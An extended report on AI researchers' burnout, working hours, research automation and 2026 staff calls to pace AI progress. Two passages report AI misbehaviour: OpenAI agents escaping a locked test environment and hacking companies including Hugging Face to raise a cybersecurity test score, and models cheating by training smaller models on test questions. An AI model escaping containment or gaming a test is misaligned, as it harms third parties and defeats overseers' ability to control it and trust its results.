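Self-determination theory connects enjoyment with three needs, all of which have become harder to meet. University researchers lose autonomy when they can't afford the experiments they want to do, when employers want only one kind of expertise, or when fashion dictates their topic. Anna Rogers, now at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Quanta Magazine that as a young postdoc she accepted that her group would have to work on BERT because it was trending. McCoy says that people now see anyone whose work is close to AI as an AI person. He is happy to work on AI because it's important, but says he would most enjoy studying obscure areas of grammar.

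A slowdown at the frontier wouldn't necessarily give these researchers more freedom. A university that can't afford 720 GPUs still couldn't afford them if companies released new models half as often. Shared software has increased autonomy in one respect. A participant in the study by Gururaja and colleagues said that new students can now start getting results within a few weeks instead of six months.

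Slower progress would probably do more for researchers' sense of competence, because students would have a better chance of finishing a project before it became obsolete. But how much a new model hurts that sense also depends on what people think the model has achieved. Rogers doesn't believe large language models have solved language, so they don't upset her. Unreliable reviewing also threatens researchers' sense of competence, and slower AI progress might not fix it. People need feedback to know whether they are getting better, and they learn little from a decision that another committee might easily have reversed.

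Relatedness, the sense of connection to colleagues, has suffered partly because the field is so much larger. The number of people publishing at the main NLP venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and older researchers remember conferences where everyone knew each other. Arguments over language models also divided colleagues. Bali left Twitter because she found it stressful to watch people she respected attack one another over a 2021 paper about the dangers of ever-larger models. The organizers of ICLR 2026 investigated reports of collusion, threats and harassment, though many of the cases involved people from outside the conference's community (ICLR, 2026).

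The field's growth has also brought new colleagues. Sam Bowman, who left New York University for Anthropic, welcomed the many talented people from other fields who became interested in language models after ChatGPT, though their ideas were often overlooked amid hasty opinions. The students Callison-Burch described formed their support groups because they were all facing the same crisis.

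## Frontier laboratories: long hours, competition and exhaustion

Researchers at frontier laboratories have computing power that universities lack, and some earn millions of dollars a year, but many say they are exhausted. No company seems to have published figures on how long its researchers work or how tired they are, so the evidence comes mostly from interviews, essays and farewell posts. One data firm has counted how many people join and leave the laboratories, but people change jobs for many reasons besides exhaustion.

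### Working hours

In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI laboratories regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week (Bradley Olson and Meghan Bobrowsky, reprinted in Mint as *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, 2025). A 100-hour week means working more than 14 hours every day. Some people can do that before a big release, but few could keep it up all year. Time-diary studies also find that people with long working weeks tend to overestimate their hours, so the Journal's figures are better evidence that the work feels relentless than of exactly how long it takes.

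Josh Batson of Anthropic, who no longer has time for social media, said he and his colleagues were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said everyone was working all the time, with no natural stopping point, according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*.

Most employees of these companies probably don't work such hours. The Journal found the fastest pace among people who improve the core models or build new abilities into products, according to extracts in JL's *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results* (2025). Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) describes them as a small group of sought-after experts, some with seven-figure pay.

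In August 2026, *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (Jacobs, 2026) summarized BBC interviews with current and former staff. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic described "sprints", intense pushes that can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. One former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours most weeks and now works 50 to 60 at an AI start-up, except during sprints. The same month, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a DeepMind engineer who described working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time".

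Some start-ups demand even more, with contracts that set an expectation of at least 80 hours a week, according to the Journal extracts. *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) described such weeks as becoming normal at AI start-ups. Others have reportedly adopted "996", a 72-hour schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week that began in China (Nolan, 2025, *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed*). The United States has no general legal limit on adults' working hours, whereas EU rules cap the average week at 48 hours, including overtime, according to Realtid's *AI skulle ge mer fritid*.

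Much of the coverage of these hours in late 2025 repeated the Journal's interviews, and much of the coverage in August 2026 repeated the BBC's, so there are fewer independent reports than headlines. As with the interviews of university researchers, people with a story to tell were probably more likely to agree to be interviewed.

### Leave and turnover

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, were on sick leave because of stress, according to SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*. A DeepMind employee told the newspaper that many people were resigning or taking leave for their mental health. These accounts don't include exact numbers or figures for earlier years, so they don't show whether the rate of such leave has risen.

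Individual cases are hard to interpret too. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced in July 2026 that she would step down because of long-term stress and health problems. She told colleagues she could no longer keep up with the pace a start-up required, according to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026). The article also mentions two executives who stepped back from other AI companies with diagnosed illnesses, but their cases are not evidence about working hours.

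In August 2026 the British firm Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

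These ratios depend on hiring as much as on departures. If 100 people a year leave a laboratory, the ratio is 5 when it hires 500 people and 2 when it hires 200, even though staff are no keener to leave. A better measure is the share of staff who leave, which can be estimated from the ratio and the company's growth:

share who leave = growth in staff / (hires per departure − 1)

Since 2022 OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. If both grew at those rates in 2025, about 21 people left OpenAI for every 100 in these jobs at the start of the year, and about 7 left Anthropic. Growth may have slowed as the companies got bigger, in which case both departure rates would be lower. Staff at both companies described sprints of over 90 hours, so long hours alone probably don't explain why people leave.

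Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% moved to a direct competitor, so most were probably not leaving mainly to rest. Current and former staff told Nolan about low morale, but also about cash offers from rivals and frustration with Google's position in the race. DeepMind researchers also complained that they couldn't get enough of Google's own AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*.

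Some employees complained of losing autonomy or the kind of work they joined to do, which shorter hours would not restore. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some papers in 2025, and a former engineer said that people hired before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, then suddenly had to build products for Google. At Meta, workers described being "drafted" onto AI projects, and one former employee told the BBC that anyone who refused had to quit.

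### How Nathan Lambert's account changed

Nathan Lambert has written about his own exhaustion twice, two and a half years apart. In *Behind the curtain* (Interconnects, April 2023), written when he worked at Hugging Face, he described a field in turmoil after ChatGPT. Companies were announcing models almost daily, and researchers dropped projects when someone else released something similar. He swung between feeling more motivated than ever and close to burnt out. He blamed the race on commercial incentives, and advised researchers to care about the process of research and not to worry about being scooped.

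He also noticed that people enjoy research most when they are obsessed with the details of a problem, and that he had become less interested in the process as his career went on. Wanting to "make it" had led him to plan less far ahead. This is one of the few places where a researcher directly links competition to less enjoyment.

By October 2025 Lambert was helping to build the OLMo models, and the work itself bothered him more than the noise. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, he compares training language models to his years as a competitive rower at Cornell University. Both involve small, repetitive tasks that people don't always want to do, and only a few chances a year to find out whether the effort has worked. He recalls that in 2023 a researcher could have an impact by playing around with one part of the training process, but says people now have to be "all-in or all-out".

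Part of this change may come from his new job. Lambert had gone from an ordinary researcher to something like a technical lead, who looks for problems anywhere in the process and finds the people and computing power to fix them. Technical leads in many industries feel that their work never ends. He also works for a non-profit that has far less money than OpenAI or Google but has to keep up with the same advances.

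He gives three reasons for the longer hours. The first is that the chance to compete at the frontier is disappearing. Established laboratories already have software, data, chips and experienced staff, and they keep improving their models while newcomers are still assembling these things. A team six months behind has to make 18 months' worth of progress in a year to catch up.

The work also increasingly rewards persistence over novelty. Lambert sees about as many obvious improvements to make as a year earlier, but each takes more effort or computing power. Much of the job is reproducing something that already works elsewhere and making it reliable. He thinks many researchers trained in the United States would rather create a masterpiece.

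The third is that a few people have to understand more and more. When ChatGPT came out, post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, had two or three stages. By 2025, teams were combining many intermediate versions of a model, and someone had to know how they all fitted together. That person can't easily hand over to a colleague for a week. Lambert says that holding so much detail in his head pushes out hobbies and peace of mind. Managers can make this worse by shrinking teams. When Meta cut 600 AI jobs in October 2025, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told staff that each person would become "more load-bearing", according to PYMNTS.

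DeepMind's experience partly supports this explanation. One engineer there told Nolan that the company had paid too little attention to coding in 2025 and lost months before it noticed, so staff had to catch up. But Google had also fallen behind when ChatGPT came out, and its Gemini 3 later beat every rival and alarmed OpenAI. Losing the chance to compete seems a bigger problem for start-ups than for Google, which has its own chips and billions of users.

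### Felix Hill on the stress of AI research

Felix Hill, a research scientist at DeepMind, published the essay *200Bn Weights of Responsibility* in October 2024 (Hill, 2024). It describes pressures at work alongside his own illness. Its observations about the profession are useful, but they can't show what caused any individual's poor health.

For Hill, the competition between a few large companies to build the best language model was itself stressful, whichever company a researcher worked for. Industrial researchers weren't used to their experiments immediately affecting their employer's income. Most findings changed a model's performance only slightly and briefly, but investors watched that performance so closely that a small change could move a company's market value by billions of dollars.

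He also found it difficult to stop thinking about work. At a friend's birthday party, a few guests who had heard that he worked for DeepMind queued to ask him about AI, the subject he most wanted to avoid. At home, even the advertisements during football matches were about AI. A shorter working week wouldn't have solved this, and a survey of working hours alone wouldn't measure it.

He also complained about the loss of scientific freedom. Large models improved so much from extra computing power that it was hard for a scientist to contribute an idea that mattered. Testing such an idea properly could mean training the biggest models several times, which even the richest companies couldn't afford. Researchers often didn't know whether they would be allowed to publish their findings, because a minor trick could give a rival an advantage.

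Hill's friends with social anxiety told him that large projects were difficult for them, and that a familiar team could break up overnight when its members left for rival companies. He doubted that starting a company would offer much escape, because he had found it lonely when he did so himself. He still called AI research a "wonderful, fulfilling profession" and hoped that talking about stress would make the work more joyful.

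### AI fatigue

*AI Fatigue*, an opinion article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, describes how its writer arrived at the office one morning and could not remember a password they had typed almost every day for a year. The writer took this as a sign of overload from trying to keep up with AI on top of regular work. Colleagues in research and engineering described a similar mixture of excitement and exhaustion.

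The article attributes this to three streams of news: papers, models and product announcements. In December 2024 researchers posted more than 6,000 AI-related papers on arXiv. By the article's estimate, reading for four hours a day would cover only 8% of them, which works out at about 15 minutes per paper. A specialist who needed only one in fifty would still have 120 papers a month, or about an hour's reading a day at that speed.

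The author explains why this is so tiring using the concept of surge capacity, the mental and physical reserves that help people through a short emergency such as a natural disaster. After ChatGPT's release, researchers drew on these reserves for more than two years with no end in sight. The idea is plausible, but the article doesn't test it. A test would need to check whether people recover when the news slows down, for example by comparing how they feel in quiet and busy months.

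The article is also less independent of the other accounts than it seems. It cites Lambert's 2023 essay on researchers' strain and Kyunghyun Cho's essay about NeurIPS on students' anxiety, and Lambert's second essay draws on the Journal's interviews. These writers may all be right, but each had read about other people's exhaustion before describing it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be.

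### Why exhausted people can enjoy their work and stay

A researcher can be worn out and still find the work meaningful. The standard questionnaire for burnout, which the psychologist Christina Maslach helped develop, has separate scales for exhaustion, cynicism about the work and the feeling of accomplishing something. Hieu Pham seems to have been both exhausted and fulfilled when he left OpenAI in February 2026. He wrote that he was proud of the work and had met "simply the best people", but also that he was burnt out, according to Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’*.

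Enjoyment can cause exhaustion, because people who find their work interesting have less reason to stop at the end of the day. Batson called his field the most interesting scientific question in the world, and Sewak said that people with good ideas don't want to leave them unexplored, so they work on them in their free time.

Exhaustion can then make the work less enjoyable. Lambert found that as he became more tired, he wrote worse and was slower to spot technical dead ends. In terms of self-determination theory, he was losing some of his sense of competence. He thinks researchers should learn from athletes, who treat rest as part of training.

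Researchers told the Journal that they worked long hours by choice. Lambert agrees, but adds that the best researchers feel they will fall behind if they don't. The choice is less free than it seems, because each person who works on Sunday raises the standard for everyone else. A whole team might prefer to take Sundays off but keep working them because nobody wants to be the first to stop.

High pay is another reason to stay. Employees who own shares in a private company may become very rich if they wait until it goes public, and DeepMind has offered some staff large bonuses not to leave. But money has less influence on people who are already wealthy. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, a journalist who had often interviewed him wrote in Fortune (2026) that money was an unlikely explanation. Several researchers told the Journal that they had no time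 to spend their earnings.

Pay may also change how people feel about the work. In Deci's puzzle experiment, interest dropped after the payments had stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that high pay has made AI researchers less interested. Hill worried that a big rise in pay could make people anxious if it came from changes they couldn't control, especially changes that made them love the job less.

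Shared purpose can keep people in their jobs even without the money. Lambert says his only reason to continue is to help make AI a wonderful technology for the world. He expects people with neither such a purpose nor the prospect of great wealth to reach their limits sooner.

### Why tiredness is not a vote for slower progress

A tired researcher might want more colleagues, a later deadline, a better manager or a month's holiday. None of these requires AI progress to slow down, and some could speed it up. DeepMind staff who were frustrated about falling behind presumably wanted their own models to improve faster. Researchers who ask for a general slowdown tend to give reasons other than exhaustion. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he objected to a race towards systems that people might not be able to control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

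News coverage sometimes blurs this difference. Pham wrote that "the intensive work came with a price", but SBS, in an article about researchers leaving over safety, paraphrased him as saying that building extremely intelligent things has a price. Pham had worried publicly about the threat from AI, but he gave burnout as his reason for leaving.

Stress from work and worry about the pace of AI progress are sometimes connected. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute attributed their stress both to tight schedules for testing models before release and to how quickly AI was advancing and spreading. Fewer releases would give them more time for each test. A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that some colleagues felt they were losing control or making something harmful. A holiday wouldn't remove the cause of their distress. Asking people only whether they are tired can't distinguish these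 cases.

### What a proper study would need

Researchers studying morale at frontier laboratories would have to survey the same people repeatedly, ideally every few months for several years, because a single survey might fall in the middle of a sprint. They should ask separately about exhaustion, enjoyment, fear of AI and preferred pace of AI progress, and have participants keep time diaries for a few randomly chosen weeks.

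The closest existing research is a University of California, Berkeley study that followed hundreds of tech workers for eight months while they used AI tools. They worked faster and took on more kinds of tasks, but their working days got longer, according to Realtid. The study covered tech workers in general, so it can't show how people who build frontier models feel.

The study would also have to keep following people who quit. If 100 employees average 5 out of 10 on an exhaustion scale and the ten most exhausted, who all score 9, leave, the average among the rest falls to about 4.6, although nobody feels any better. A list like Zeki's could help a team find participants and track them when they change employers. It would also include people who don't publish papers, whom the big surveys of AI researchers miss.

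Finally, the team would need a comparison group from other demanding professions, such as hospital doctors, corporate lawyers and investment bankers. Suppose the share of exhausted people rises from 40% to 55% at AI laboratories, and from 35% to 45% in the comparison group. The extra increase at the laboratories is

(55 − 40) − (45 − 35) = 5 percentage points

Without the comparison, all 15 points might look like an effect of the AI race. Even the remaining five points could have another cause, because bankers and doctors differ from AI researchers in age, pay and job security. Software engineers at technology companies outside AI would be a useful second comparison group, because many live in the same cities as AI researchers and have similar training.

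## When AI takes over parts of research: the 2026 debate about what is left to do

At the ICML conference in Seoul in July 2026, machine learning researchers worried about what they would do if AI automated their jobs. Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter for The Information, called this an identity crisis, like the one software engineers were already having. In panel discussions, researchers asked OpenAI executives how close the company was to recursive self-improvement. Palazzolo didn't try to measure how widespread the worry was, but it was common enough that one of the keynotes was about it.

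Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist behind the idea of AI as "normal technology", gave that keynote. He argued that researchers will still have plenty to do, but that much of the work will be different, according to the transcript, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026).

### Narayanan's answer

Narayanan's argument depends on how easily people can check the result of a task. A programmer can quickly measure whether new code runs faster, and AI does well at tasks like that. It's much harder to check whether a research question is worth asking, so he expects people to keep that part of the job.

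He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and taking responsibility for the finished product. Writing and debugging was only about a third of the work. Even if AI did that third instantly, an engineer would finish projects only 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as fast.

Palazzolo summarized the talk as a prediction that researchers will come up with ideas while AI runs the experiments. Narayanan said that AI lacks creativity, but he put more emphasis on evaluation, which means working out how well AI systems perform and which direction the field should take. He compared the change to sailors going from rowing a boat to steering a ship, and suggested that perhaps half the papers at a conference like ICML should be about evaluation. He also called automated peer review a trap, though a tempting one because submissions are growing so fast.

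Many researchers would be happy to spend more time on ideas and less on running experiments, but evaluation appeals to them less. Narayanan admitted that it has less status in the field than building models, and said of the change, "Many of us will be sad about it, and that's okay." To support his optimism about jobs, he cited professions such as radiology, where employment has grown despite AI, but people can keep their jobs and still lose the part of the work that attracted them.

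Narayanan seems to be enjoying the change. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working with AI, and says he feels as if he is always on a treadmill but also has superpowers. As a professor who leads an evaluation team, he already does the kind of work he expects to be in demand.

### How much OpenAI had automated by October

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". The September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

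The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates vary a lot by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others from the same study reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Some rows are broad categories that may include tasks from other rows.

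| Kind of work | Share completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March could come from changes in what researchers ask agents to do. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve serving code. If monitoring grows from a fifth of these tasks to three fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of task.

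The table only partly fits Narayanan's argument. Agents did badly at creating environments to train and evaluate models, which supports his view that evaluation is hard to automate. But they did worst at model-serving code, and an engineer can check fairly easily whether it is fast and correct. They did much better at communication, which is harder to check. Perhaps the communication tasks were mostly simple status updates, or OpenAI's serving code is unusually complicated. Either way, how easily people can check a result doesn't predict very well what AI can do.

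These numbers also give some idea of what a researcher's day is like. According to iXBT, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October. If each agent has a 46% chance of finishing its task without help, and one agent's success doesn't affect another's, the chance that all four do is

0.46⁴ ≈ 4%

So a researcher with four such tasks under way would nearly always have at least one to fix. Someone who likes variety might enjoy that, but a person who went into research to think about one hard problem for hours probably wouldn't.

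Researchers may also have less reason to talk to each other. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments, but fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The respondents clearly find the agents useful, but neither question was about whether they would enjoy working with fewer colleagues.

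### Who has the ideas

If Narayanan is right, people should still be coming up with the important ideas at OpenAI, and in September they apparently were. Researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. They were less sure about GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Infobae reports that they had developed some of its ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

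People aren't neutral judges of their own contributions. A researcher who asks an agent for twenty suggestions and picks the best one may sincerely remember it as their own idea. The September edition also reports that high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text that agents produced, but this doesn't prove much either, because a decision about which project to pursue might take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines.

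OpenAI's researchers still thought they were better than AI at choosing what to work on, but one of them had no confidence that this would last long.

Narayanan expects it to last because he considers creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". That may be true of poetry, but a mathematical proof can be very creative and still be checkable. Two months after his talk, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Ideas in AI research can be checked too, though less cleanly. A team can train one model with a new idea and one without it, and see which does better. These comparisons can be expensive, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, but they give AI systems a way to learn which ideas work.

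The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, defends a position close to Narayanan's. He argues that the creative core of mathematics is finding new concepts, and that proofs are not its main purpose. For example, Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree, but Galois explained why, with a theory that transformed algebra. Klainerman expects AI to help with proofs while people supply the concepts.

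Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees. In a lecture in July he predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralizes young mathematicians. But it could still be correct, and results since July have made it look more plausible.

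Palazzolo also reported on a test of AI's creativity in AI research. A team from several German institutions and the company Thoughtful Lab asked leading models to improve four smaller ones. The leading models improved them, though not quite as well as people would have. They mostly used conventional methods, and sometimes cheated by training the smaller models on the test questions. Ben Rank, one of the researchers, expected AI to match people at this work by December.

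### Are the enjoyable tasks going first?

Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers which parts of their work they enjoy and compared the answers with what agents can do. OpenAI's agents are best at monitoring training runs, which means watching for signs that something has gone wrong, often for days. Probably not many people would miss doing that. Nathan Lambert, who finds much of model training repetitive, might be glad to hand some of it over.

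Other cases are less clear. OpenAI's staff say agents are excellent at troubleshooting research infrastructure, which some researchers find a tedious interruption. Others consider tracking down a strange bug the best part of their week.

Automation also creates new chores, so it could replace one of a researcher's dull tasks with another. In a 2026 survey of 28,945 software developers by the programming-tools company JetBrains, 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). Some OpenAI researchers complained about "AI slop" that they had to check closely.

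METR (2026) came closer to surveying the right people. Between February and April it asked 349 technical workers about AI tools, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median participant reported working three times as fast, and said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. But people might pay that much only because they can't compete without the tools. METR mainly asked about speed and the value of people's work, not enjoyment. It also recruited some participants through its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

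The widely cited 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* should not count as evidence. It reported that an AI tool had made materials scientists less satisfied with their jobs, but MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

### What young mathematicians said

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of early-career mathematicians, has the most detailed comments on how AI is changing people's feelings about research. Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff of MIT ran the survey online from September 17 to October 8, 2026. They asked colleagues at other universities to send it to their departments, and it also spread through group chats. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs.

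Brandenberger and her colleagues asked participants whether AI had made them more or less motivated, whether they enjoyed using it for research, and how they would feel if it solved a problem they had worked on. They also asked whether participants would still want a career in mathematics if the main creative task became "proof digestion", which means helping other people understand proofs that a computer has already checked. They deliberately published the answers with almost no analysis. The only result they singled out was that about 70% had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

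They warn that this was not a rigorous study, and that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and whom they contacted. Nearly everyone responded before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts, so opinions may have changed since. Nobody knows how many people received the form, so the response rate is unknown. But even if people who had become less likely to stay were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 54%.

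Brandenberger and her colleagues also published about half of the written comments, chosen at random. Many are about losing a sense of competence. One participant spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, and then AI immediately found a much shorter one. The participant was upset and now leaves technical proofs to AI. Another lets AI explain difficult papers and feels that "this is making me stupider". A third used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to see the solutions, but missed struggling with a problem, which had been fun and rewarding.

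Other comments are about relationships with colleagues. One participant loves sharing unfinished work but is now afraid to, in case someone gives the problem to an AI system. A visitor to another participant's group gave an AI system a problem that the group had decided to solve mostly without AI. Someone whose professors kept asking them to check AI-generated proofs felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker".

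Some participants were happier. One gets stuck much less often because AI always has another suggestion, although those suggestions can make it harder to notice an obvious idea that isn't among them. Another was fairly relaxed about AI proving theorems, because the point had always been to know the answer. Several hoped that departments would care less about how many papers people publish and more about good teaching.

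Two participants described how AI can make work both more productive and less enjoyable. One writes and tests code many times faster, but finds the loss of control depressing and feels both motivated and demotivated. The other gets more done and spends more time on the big picture, but expects AI to take over that part within a year or so.

Mathematicians are a poor stand-in for AI researchers. Proofs are central to mathematicians' work, and AI has become very good at them. AI researchers run experiments, some of which take weeks however good the software is. They also helped create the technology, so they may be partly proud when AI solves a problem they were working on, whereas a mathematician may feel that a company has taken the problem.

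### Software developers

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has surveyed developers for sixteen years. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses, of which 18,876 included an answer about job satisfaction. Among these, 22% were happy at work, 33% were not happy, and 45% chose the middle option, "complacent". A complacent person is usually pleased with things, so some of the 45% may be more content than the headlines suggest.

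Stack Overflow says developers are less happy in 2026, which is true compared with 2025, when 24% were happy according to its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). But the 2026 figures are nearly the same as those for 2024, when 20% were happy and, according to ShiftMag's *80% of developers are unhappy*, about a third were unhappy and almost half were in between. Developers started using AI much more between 2024 and 2026, so if it were making large numbers of them miserable, the share of happy developers should have fallen.

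The comparison isn't perfect. AI may have made some people happier and others less happy, or its effect may have cancelled out a change in the job market. The mix of people taking the survey may also have changed. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who worked alone, for example as freelancers, rose from 4% to 10.5%. Many people visit Stack Overflow less because AI can answer their simple questions, so those who still visit often enough to notice the survey may be unusual.

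Developers can be unhappy at work and still like AI. In 2026, 62% had a favourable opinion of using AI tools in their work, rising to 71% among people who use AI daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Daily use may have improved their opinion of AI, or people who already liked it may have chosen to use it more.

Other surveys of developers are just as mixed. In the JetBrains survey, 55% said AI had made them more creative, but 46% felt less ownership of their code. Three quarters would choose the same career again, according to ITmedia's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026). *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026) reports that in another survey, State of Devs 2026, 2,943 of the 5,463 participants (54%) said they had lost motivation. Of those asked, 46% disagreed that AI had been good for their state of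 mind. Yet the share who had ever experienced burnout stayed at 62% from the year before.

These surveys cover developers of many kinds of software. Some AI researchers write code all day and may feel much the same about AI tools. But researchers often choose the question they work on, while developers usually start with something a customer wants, and OpenAI's figures suggest that people are keeping the choice of question for longer than other parts of the job. A researcher who wanted to discover something may also feel that a discovery made by AI belongs to someone else, whereas a developer can still enjoy a working program that AI wrote.

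### Enjoying the work or the result

Marc Backes, a senior software engineer at Directus, used to love building features and solving technical problems. He now spends more time asking AI agents to do this and finds the work "definitely less fulfilling". Simon Willison, who founded the open-source project Datasette, finds his work "a lot more fulfilling" because he can finish projects alone that would once have needed a small team. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) quotes both from interviews with Business Insider.

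Willison is his own boss, which spares him many of the demands other developers face. Autonomy probably helps, but it doesn't fully explain the difference. Backes has a manager who isn't pushing him to use AI, but he still feels pressure from the industry as a whole. Even Willison finds it exhausting to keep up with new tools.

They also seem to enjoy different things. Backes misses solving the problem, while Willison is glad to have the finished project. Similarly, one of the mathematicians misses the struggle and another just wants to know the answer. AI tools may make work less enjoyable for people who like the process and more enjoyable for those who mainly want the result. A handful of comments isn't enough to establish this, and many people like both.

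METR suggests that a future survey could take AI tools away from randomly chosen participants for a month to find out how much the tools are worth to them. If METR also asked participants beforehand what they liked about their work, and every few days how much they were enjoying it, it could compare how people who like different things about their work feel with and without AI. Participants might find a month without AI unpleasant simply because their colleagues still have it, so it would be better to take the tools away from whole teams.

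Willison's exhaustion comes from the speed of new releases, so slower AI progress might help him. Backes would still have today's agents if progress stopped tomorrow. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry slows down because of the growing dangers of AI.

One of the young mathematicians would prefer never to use AI for mathematics, but feels forced to use it because others are working faster with it. This person would strictly follow rules on AI use if the whole field agreed on them. Mathematicians could adopt such rules without waiting for AI companies to slow down, but they would have to trust one another to follow them. Another participant already suspects colleagues of hiding how much they use AI.

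## From private doubt to public statements: laboratory staff in 2026

The large surveys probably miss many of the people who build the most capable models. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement about the pace of AI progress, and a few employees resigned and explained why. They said a lot about risk and pace, but very little about whether they enjoyed their work.

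### The July statement

On July 28, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

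A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident probably attracted signatures, but Anthropic had already called on June 4 for a way to coordinate a global pause.

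The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted only the option of a pause later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers' published comments differ widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think AI is advancing dangerously fast yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a careless attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who ran the conference polls about AGI, thinks people must slow the race to survive. In a survey, Hadfield might choose "current speed" and Gao "much slower", so the signatures don't show how many laboratory employees want slower progress now.

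Few signers described how they felt about their own work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find but now rather wishes they were harder, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Penington now seems to see success at work as a reason to worry.

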